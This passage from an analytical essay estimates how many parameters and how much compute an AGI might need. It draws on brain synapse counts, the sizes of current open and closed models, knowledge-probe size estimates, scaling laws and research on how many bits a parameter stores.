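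One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so the grids would be mostly zeros, and the commenter put the real requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes would reply that a program needn't copy the brain's wiring. As before, the objection is correct for a simulated brain but may not apply to a program that does the same job differently.

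### One parameter per synapse

The simplest way to estimate a model size from the brain is to count one parameter per synapse. Both act as connection strengths that change with learning. They may also hold similar amounts of information. The estimates Carlsmith collects range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits per synapse, and developers often store parameters in 4 bits.

At one parameter per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses give 100 trillion parameters, about 36 times as many as Kimi K3 has, and 10¹⁵ give a quadrillion. Someone could argue for counting only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, and some people born without a cerebellum reportedly had only mildly affected intelligence. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, that makes 16 to 160 trillion parameters. But most neurons in the cerebellum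 have few synapses, so leaving them out lowers the estimate by less than their number suggests.

A forecaster can also work backwards from running compute to a model's size, using the rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token. Even an exact figure for running compute doesn't determine the size, because the answer also depends heavily on speed. At the 62 tokens per second of the Kimi K3 example, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would run a model with 8 trillion active parameters. At 3 tokens per second, roughly the speed of speech, the same compute would run one with about 170 trillion.

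### How much a brain knows

Byrnes rejects the synapse count as a guide to memory. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or 0.001 bits per synapse. He reasoned from a language model to the brain:

1. At least 10% or so of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge that a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities and insects.
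2. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would probably fit into 100 gigabytes without getting much worse.
3. GPT-3 knows perhaps 100 times as much of this material as any person, so a person's share would fit into about 1 gigabyte.
4. If a tenth of the cortex holds 1 gigabyte, the whole cortex holds about 10.

As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems high to him if anything.

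The third step is the weakest. GPT-3 could recite far more facts than any person, but people also know how things feel, how their friends behave and which of two plans is likely to go wrong. A commenter objected that Byrnes was assuming what he had to prove, that a 2022 language model already stored everything needed for human-level language. Byrnes replied that networks for speech, vision and robot movement are small too, and asked what the missing hundreds of gigabytes could consist of.

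Another commenter offered a partial answer by citing Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte each, that is 9 gigabytes of text, which Byrnes thinks good compression might reduce to about 3. But Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress, and had an ordinary person's other knowledge. In June 2024, Byrnes wrote that his claim of 10 gigabytes was "feeling pretty shaky" and that he was more comfortable with a limit of about 100 gigabytes.

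| Basis | Storage | Parameters, at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 gigabytes | 20 billion |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 gigabytes | 200 billion |
| One parameter per synapse | 50 terabytes | 100 trillion |

Even after the revision, the synapse count gives a model 500 times as large. The parameter figures for Byrnes are also optimistic, because they require a model to fill every bit with useful knowledge.

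### Why the two counts differ so much

A synapse both stores a strength and carries out the calculation that uses it. A computer separates these jobs, so a processor can fetch one number from memory and use it in a thousand calculations. A brain can't move its stored strengths around like that, and Byrnes suggests that a piece of knowledge needed in a thousand places may therefore require a thousand synapses.

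The early visual system is the clearest case. Byrnes thinks it consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches of cortex, each of which handles a tiny part of the field of view. Every patch has to detect edges, and presumably each has to learn how by itself. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, learns one edge detector and applies it across the whole image. But the visual cortex makes up only about 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes says he has no comparably neat explanation for most of the rest.

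A model's capacity can also far exceed what it has learned. Byrnes gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a single token, which has room for a great deal of knowledge but contains almost none. He thinks spare capacity helps by letting a learner keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence for one of them builds up. That would explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

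Which count to use therefore depends on the forecast. Useful content is the better guide to the size of the smallest program that could do what an adult does. An estimate of how large a model developers will have to train should be higher, to allow for the spare capacity, though probably not as high as the full synapse count, since some of the brain's synapses make up for unreliable cells. A machine that has to keep learning on the job needs some of that spare capacity for as long as it works. Byrnes thinks such learning is essential for AGI, but he guesses that keeping track of the unlikely ideas involves less than 1% of the brain's signals.

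### Cannell's objection about memory

Jacob Cannell, who has written several analyses of brains and AI hardware, criticised a draft of the post. According to Byrnes, Cannell thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards instead of one, because of memory rather than arithmetic. His main point is that storing knowledge compactly requires extra computation. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but looking one up takes almost no work. The rule for multiplying takes up hardly any space, but a computer has to apply it every time. If the brain spreads its knowledge over 100 trillion synapses to save work, a program that stored the same knowledge in 10 gigabytes might need far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

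Byrnes replied by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the tenth of the cortex that does work similar to GPT-3's uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. He estimated that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP in total. GPT-3 would therefore need only a tenth of the arithmetic even though it stores its knowledge more compactly, while Cannell's argument implies the opposite.

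This reply is less decisive than it looks. A forward and backward pass takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so GPT-3 needs about 10¹² FLOP per token, and its advantage shrinks to a factor of three. If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the lower end of Byrnes's range, the brain has the advantage instead. It is also far from clear that producing one token is equivalent to thinking one thought. Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after hearing from Cannell.

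Byrnes's change from 10 to 100 gigabytes also weakens the case that a gaming computer would be enough. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at about 1,000 gigabytes per second. It could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge and read all of it 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit, and fetching the rest from elsewhere in the computer is much slower. Byrnes kept his probabilities the same, partly because people seem to use only a small part of their knowledge at any moment, which is why a friend can jog your memory. A gaming computer might therefore still be enough, but the program would need to predict well which part to fetch.

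If Byrnes is wrong about memory, many companies could still afford the hardware, though hardly any individuals could. A commenter who works on AI chips allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses and calculated that this would require 960 data-centre cards, costing perhaps $50 million in total.

### Is the brain an upper bound?

Carlsmith compares his method to planning a bridge by studying the only existing one. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might use far fewer.

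The brain's compute is an upper bound only for someone who has an equally good design. An engineer who doesn't know how to build an arch may use a million bricks and still fail. Byrnes thinks his own estimate is most likely to be badly wrong because researchers could miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. The first AGI could then need much more compute to run than a brain, even if later versions need less, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s isn't a reliable ceiling for forecasting when the first AGI will arrive.

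How likely this is depends partly on how carefully evolution engineered the brain. Byrnes mostly disagrees with people who think it contains a great deal of finely tuned machinery that programmers would struggle to reproduce. He expects a small team to manage the necessary tuning by trial and error. He also doubts that a better design would save much, apart from the advantages of silicon. As an example of those advantages, he suspects that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, so a computer wouldn't need one.

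Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Carlsmith, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, the brain's computation would also be close to the minimum needed. A bar that includes every human ability is therefore more likely to require as much computation as the brain uses than a bar that leaves out, say, fast movement in a crowd.

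### Smaller than an insect

Christiano also points out that a hard task can need little computation. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, he said that "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain" can play chess much better than a human. He thought it conceivable that a mind no more intelligent than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat people at both.

Byrnes checked the chess claim and found it plausible. A strong chess network has fewer than about 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses. By Carlsmith's method, running a billion synapses would need 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The chess network applies most of its parameters at each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position can take about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP. Because the program evaluates many positions per move, it may still do as much arithmetic as a bee's brain or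 more, but probably far less than a human brain. This is good evidence that a narrow task can need much less than a human brain. Science may be different, as Christiano himself said, because it makes better use of the brain than chess does.

Yudkowsky went much further, saying that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level general intelligence for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought getting close might take them a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

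The published objections concern the 286. Performing a few operations on every pixel of a live video would exceed what the chip can do, and it can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little for what a person needs to know about the world. The memory objection applies almost equally to a typical home computer from 1995, which had 8 or 16 megabytes of memory and ran at around 100 megahertz. That is roughly a thousandth of Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes and a millionth of his 10¹⁴ operations per second. A hard disk would add storage but would be very slow to search. Yudkowsky could be right only if nearly everything a brain stores and does is unnecessary for intelligence, and none of the evidence from the brain suggests that.

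### An easier test with a higher estimate

The choice of person makes little difference to an estimate based on the brain. Carlsmith uses a generic human brain, while Byrnes sets a far higher bar, a machine as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann. Both can use the same calculation because human brains differ in size by at most about a factor of two, which is negligible when the estimate spans four orders of magnitude. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out a bar that combines the best performers in every field.

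The type of machine a forecaster imagines makes a much larger difference. In January 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus was asking how much compute it would take to run a machine with human-level abilities five years after its first demonstration. The median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. That is enough compute for Kimi K3 to generate about 23,000 streams of text at once.

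The Metaculus figure is higher than Byrnes's even though its test was much easier to pass, which is odd if harder tasks need more computation. Byrnes suggests that an enlarged language model might pass the easier test by brute force, in which case it could be huge. He is confident that a machine like von Neumann would need important new ideas, which could also make it much more efficient. The forecasters may also have assumed that algorithms would hardly improve, or been swayed by an argument that evolution must have brought the brain close to Landauer's limit. Byrnes rejects that argument because a spike uses a lot of energy just to travel along a fibre, which involves no computation.

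His explanation for the difference is plausible but hard to check, since most of the forecasters didn't publish their reasons. It implies that a forecaster can't just raise the Metaculus median to allow for a harder bar. A harder test usually requires a larger model if the design is fixed, but a model with a new design could pass the harder test and still be smaller than the one that passes the easier test.

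## Estimate the size from models that already exist

If an AI model of known size has cleared a bar, that size is enough, and a forecaster doesn't have to decide how many parameters correspond to a synapse. For a bar that no model has cleared, the forecaster has to extrapolate from how performance has improved with size, which brings back much of the uncertainty.

### The largest open models

The strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot AI reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming jobs, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test, the model also built a simulator of human walking. The simulated person at first collapsed within seconds, but the model kept correcting its work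 until the person walked for 11.2 seconds.

The benchmark comparison may make K3.1 Pro look better than it is relative to the closed models, because they ran "with fallback", which presumably means that their safeguards passed some requests to weaker models. The Agent Arena ranking, which estimates how much better or worse than average each model does in people's actual work sessions, is less favourable. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open models but only 13th overall. It was 5.1% better than average, while K3, a model of the same size, was 0.9% better.

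DeepSeek, another Chinese company, gets close to the same level with a much smaller model. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which it uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash beats the company's earlier V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It does not beat V4-Pro on knowledge, according to 量子位's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*. Osawa reports in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that an October update brought V4.1-Flash even closer to the frontier.

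DeepSeek doesn't seem to have concluded that small models are enough. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the company was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion.

Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of AI ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests. So, roughly speaking, 3 trillion parameters are enough for most of what the best closed models could do four to ten months earlier.

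### Infer a closed model's size from its price and speed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer them, for example from price and speed. A server has to read a model's active parameters from memory to produce a token, so a larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied this method to GPT-4o. OpenAI then served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Assuming that the necessary chips cost $3 an hour each, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4. That would be around 200 billion parameters, though he warned that the figure could easily be off by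 a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o.

These estimates suggest that a long trend of growth in model size had reversed. OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. At that pace, the largest models would have had nearly 10 trillion by the end of 2024. Open models are better evidence of the reversal because their sizes are public. Meta's Llama 3.3, with only 70 billion parameters, beat the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests.

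Erdil gives several reasons for the shrinkage:

- ChatGPT's popularity made running costs more important, so companies trained smaller models on more data.
- They used large models to teach small ones, a method known as distillation.
- New research showed that earlier models had been too large for the amount of data they learned from.
- Models began to reason at length before answering, which made cheap, fast tokens more valuable.
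- Companies could spend computation on generating better training data instead of on a larger model.

He didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the correction from the new research could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump as suddenly again. Better chips would also make larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

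The price method has become harder to use since then. Speed depends mainly on active parameters, and V4.1-Flash uses only 3% of its parameters to write a token. Someone who assumed the same share of active parameters as in an older design would badly underestimate its total size. Outsiders also don't know how much of the price is profit.

### Count the obscure facts a model knows

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates size from knowledge instead. A model can't work out the year in which somebody founded an obscure museum, so it has to store the answer, and storage takes parameters. The method goes as follows:

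1. Collect 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. A model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest, while the hardest defeated all six of the reference models that Li used to set the levels. Many ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on.
2. Put the questions to open models of known size. Li used 93, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.
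3. Fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of total parameters. Accuracy rises by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.
4. Put the same questions to a closed model and read its size off the line.

For example, a score of 72.2% corresponds to about 1 trillion parameters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which is 8.3 points higher, so its estimated size is 10^(8.3/15.9) times as large, or about 3.3 trillion parameters. Li's estimates for some of the best-known models are below.

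| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
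| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

Each range extends a factor of about 3.2 on either side of the estimate, but the real uncertainty is greater for the largest models. Li had very few open models with a trillion parameters or more, so the line is mostly an extrapolation at that size.

The estimate also depends heavily on the scoring rule. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, subtracted points for wrong answers and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Outside readers then found that Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that roughly a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version removes 89 faulty questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, which gives the 4.7 trillion in the table. The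 largest of these estimates is more than six times the smallest, although the model's answers hardly changed.

A model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that can't answer. Li thinks the estimates for Claude Opus fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8 because the later versions refuse far more often. Estimates for models that often refuse are therefore best treated as minimums.

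GPT-4 provides a rough check because it is widely reported to have 1.8 trillion parameters. Its score of 68.6% corresponds to about 630 billion on Li's line, around a third of that. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which corresponds to about 390 billion. By this measure GPT-4 was 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, while Erdil's estimate implies about eight times. Both could be roughly right about different things if GPT-4o was trained on more text per parameter and so filled more of its capacity with facts. But the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either method alone.

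### Why the questions don't measure reasoning

Li's results suggest that the questions measure storage. Among models built from separate experts, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters, as expected if the facts are spread over all the experts. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend longer on each answer, scored only about one point more than the ordinary versions in three of four comparisons.

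Newer open models also contain no more knowledge than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that requires more reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. A company could therefore build a model that reasons very well but looks small on Li's test, so the estimates aren't a reliable way to rank models by intelligence.

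### Models grew again

Erdil was right that models would stop shrinking, at least among open ones. The largest open model he mentioned in December 2024 was Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Kimi K3, released less than two years later, is seven times as large.

The trend in closed models' sizes is less clear. Li's range for GPT-5 extends well above and well below GPT-4's reported size, so it can't settle Erdil's 80% forecast. Taken literally, the estimates imply that OpenAI's models shrank after GPT-5, to about a trillion parameters or less in most versions from 5.1 to 5.4, and then grew several-fold with GPT-5.5.

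Companies choose a model's size to suit their customers, chips and data, and they can switch to larger or smaller models within a year. A forecaster would do better to extrapolate training compute than parameter counts.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how well a model will do from its size and data. The best known comes from the research behind Chinchilla, a language model that Hoffmann and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022:

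loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The constant 1.69 stands for the part of human writing that no model could predict. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite data.

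DeepMind's earlier model Gopher is a good example to compare with Chinchilla, because both took a similar amount of compute to train.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
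| **Predicted loss** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, because Gopher was trained on too little data. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data could not get its loss below 1.94. Erdil credits the Chinchilla research with making later models smaller.

A forecaster can't use the formula to calculate how large AGI must be, because nobody knows what loss corresponds to doing a job or proving a theorem.

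### The direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to fill this gap, which they called the direct approach. They asked how low a model's loss would have to be before a judge couldn't tell its writing from a person's. They reasoned that a model that can write whole scientific papers indistinguishable from those of human scientists can presumably do the intellectual work behind them.

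The method relies on a fact from information theory. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the unpredictable part (1.69 in the formula) is also the average evidence that each token of text gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote it. An example with round numbers shows how this leads to a size:

1. Suppose the judge wants odds of 9 to 1 before deciding. That takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats of evidence.
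2. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the minimum, so an ideal judge needs about nine tokens to identify it.
3. For a paper of 7,000 tokens to pass, the excess must be no more than 2.2 / 7,000, or about 0.0003.
4. Real judges are much worse than ideal ones. If they need 50 times as much text, an excess of 0.016 is enough.
5. According to the scaling law, the cheapest way to get there is a model with about 100 trillion parameters trained on 5 × 10¹⁶ tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

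DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, according to 量子位, so the imaginary model needs more than a thousand times as much data. If V4.1-Flash used 16 billion parameters for each token, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seven-millionth of the total in step 5.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If judges need 10 times as much text as an ideal judge, rather than 50 times, the required compute rises by a factor of about 36,000. The scaling law is also uncertain. In 2024, Besiroglu and other researchers refitted it to data recovered from the Chinchilla paper and got different constants, which reduce the answer in step 5 to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They estimated the unpredictable part at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference is eight times the excess allowed for the model in the example, so the calculation requires far more precision than the data can provide.

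Barnett and Besiroglu presented the method as a way to find an upper bound, and it makes more sense that way because a model can do a job as well as a person without imitating one perfectly. A judge might recognise a machine's paper by its punctuation, for example, even if the science was excellent. But papers leave out most of the failed attempts and laboratory work that led to them, so a perfect imitator of papers might still be a poor scientist.

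### Training by trial and error

The direct approach assumes that a model gets its abilities by learning to predict human text. That described language models reasonably well in early 2023, but developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. The extra post-training that produced K3.1 Pro was largely reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at programming but worse at predicting what a person would write.

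Current models also think before answering and may write thousands of tokens of working before a one-line solution. The scaling law has no term for that extra computation. GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI almost certainly used far less than 10³¹ FLOP to train it. The upper bound therefore still holds, but anyone who used it as a central estimate of the training compute needed for research-level mathematics would have predicted that ability much too late.

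It may be less misleading for other work. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for a proof or a program. For tasks like running a school or judging whether a research question is worth years of effort, models probably still depend more on what they learn from human text.

### How the sizes compare with the brain

A model with one parameter per synapse would have about 100 trillion parameters, more than six times the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5. But existing models already have far more than the 200 billion parameters implied by Byrnes's later estimate of what a brain stores, though his figure assumes a better design than anyone has now.

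Nobody has publicly tested a model with 100 trillion parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain, and the main reason is probably cost. Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could run one at 10 to 20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million tokens. That comes to between $108 and $216 an hour, which is close to what a skilled professional charges. He expected most customers to prefer a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that thinks for longer. The fact that nobody has tested a larger model is therefore only weak evidence about whether AGI needs one.

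### Which bars the models have cleared

The table shows whether a model of known size has cleared the bar set by each of several definitions and benchmarks discussed earlier.

| Bar | Has a model cleared it? | Size known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (Level 1 of the ladder by Morris and colleagues) | Yes, by 2023 | 70 billion parameters |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Nearly: GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% | None, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's size |
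| 100% in *A Definition of AGI* | No: GPT-5 scored 57% | None |
| Above the human median in all ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Nobody has published the measurements | None |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | Nobody has shown this | None |

The 70 billion figure is the parameter count of Llama 3.3, which presumably qualifies because it outperforms the original GPT-4. The known sizes are for low bars partly because closed models, whose sizes are usually unpublished, tend to clear the high bars first. If open models stay four to ten months behind closed ones, there may soon be a published size for a model that can do research-level mathematics.

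Size may not be the reason current models fail the bars at the bottom of the table. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 at the same size, and V4.1-Flash overtook V4-Pro with about a third of the parameters. A model with 3 trillion parameters might therefore already be large enough to clear some of these bars, given better training or a way to keep learning. If it isn't, a forecaster can't tell from existing models how much larger it would have to be.

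## Work out how much of the size is stored knowledge

Language models store far more facts than any person knows, and storing them takes parameters. A model that only has to match a person might therefore be smaller than today's largest models. Whether it could be a little smaller or a thousand times smaller depends mostly on how well a model can reason with few stored facts.

### The cognitive core

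Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, thinks that a model could reason very well while knowing little. He described this "cognitive core" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that training on internet text does two unrelated things. The model picks up facts, and it develops general procedures for solving problems and for learning from the text in front of it. Karpathy wants to remove most of the facts and keep the procedures. The resulting model would recognise when it didn't know something and look it up.

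He guessed that a very good core might need only about a billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Models are so large partly because their training data is poor. He said a random document from a training set is mostly rubbish, and developers have to build very large models to compress it all. Most of that compression is memorization, so a model trained on cleaner data could be much smaller.

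His other reason is that a good memory can make it harder to generalize. A language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice, which no person can do. Karpathy thinks people's bad memories force them to look for general patterns, while models rely too much on what they remember and struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet.

Patel thought a billion parameters might be far too many. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, was much better than the original GPT-4, which had over a trillion. He suggested that if such progress continued for ten years, the core might need only tens of millions. Karpathy answered that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He added that a model needs some basic knowledge because it can't think properly if it has to look everything up.

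Both figures are intuitions. Karpathy was imagining a model 20 years away, so his figure of a billion parameters is a guess about the smallest possible model and is little help in estimating the size of the first AGI. Patel's comparison is more useful now, because if he is right about gpt-oss-20b, the size known to be enough for Level 1 of the ladder falls from 70 billion parameters to about 20 billion.

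Joscha Bach goes further still. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and, as Musser reports, shouldn't have to take in the entire internet. People are good evidence that a system could learn from less text. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through about 550 million words in 50 years, and the training text of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is roughly 60,000 times as long. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people also learn by watching and doing. But the human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so people's ability to learn from so little reading is no evidence that the system could be small.

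### Can a model reason without the facts?

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, likes the idea of a core that could run on a phone but doubts that developers can separate reasoning from facts. People learn techniques from concrete examples, and he suggests that a model may still need those examples to use the techniques. A mathematician who had forgotten every proof by induction would probably struggle to notice when induction might help.

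Goedecke also worries that reasoning itself may take many parameters. He cites Anthropic research that found better abstractions in larger models. Asked about dogs, a small model activates only a pattern for dogs, while a large one also has recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning requires broad abstractions and they don't fit into a small model, removing the facts won't be enough.

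Karpathy could reply that ordinary small models have to use much of their limited space for facts, which may crowd out the abstractions. A developer could test this by training a small model on text with few facts and checking whether the missing patterns appear. Until someone runs that test, Goedecke's objection is a good reason to doubt the figure of a billion, but it doesn't suggest a better one.

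His remaining objection is about demand. People once said that a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a phone would be transformative. Small models are now better than GPT-3.5, yet he considers them mostly toys, because people can get much better results from large ones. Demand affects which models companies will build, but not how small a model could be and still match a person.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

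Facts are easier to measure than reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They trained language models on biographies of these people.

Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, for example, so each date carries about 16 bits. The five facts about a person add up to about 47 bits. The researchers then used a model's accuracy to work out the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

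Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so one biography took up about 23 parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined contain. Models with separate experts stored nearly as much. One design that used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time had a total capacity just 1.3 times lower.

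In a later paper, *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no facts or patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained models could compress them. (The lead author is John Morris, not the Morris of the "Levels of AGI" paper.) They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

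| What the model learned | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 |
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Random labels | 0.8 |
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times, with parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times, in text that is seven-eighths junk | 0.05 |

The figure for random labels comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used much the same method as the random-string experiment on a different task and design. So the number of bits per parameter isn't fixed. The models in the main table of the random-string study also had at most 6.9 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 400,000 times as large. The 2-bit figure is the better guide to how many facts a model can hold, because the models in the experiment behind that figure could use what they had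 stored to answer questions.

The last row of the table supports Karpathy's complaint about training data. Junk data reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text may be easier than cleaning the data. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of the useful text, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A website's name might serve as such a marker.

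His view of memory also has some support. Morris and Sitawarin's team found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, then began to replace them with general patterns. But a large model also runs out of room if it is trained on enough text, so the finding doesn't favour small models in particular.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models are catching up with larger ones. For each model, they estimated how large a model from a fixed reference family would have to be to get the same score. They divided that size by the model's actual size to get its density. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4.

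Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months (Tsinghua University, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*). At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year.

In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B about four months later with 35% of the parameters. Some of the researchers worked for ModelBest, a company behind the MiniCPM models, so they had an interest in showing that small models do well. The researchers acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. All five benchmarks were public, and developers had good reason to train for them.

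The trend can't continue for long, because it would shrink a model from a trillion parameters to a billion in about three years, and to a million in another three. That makes it a poor basis for forecasting when Karpathy's core will arrive.

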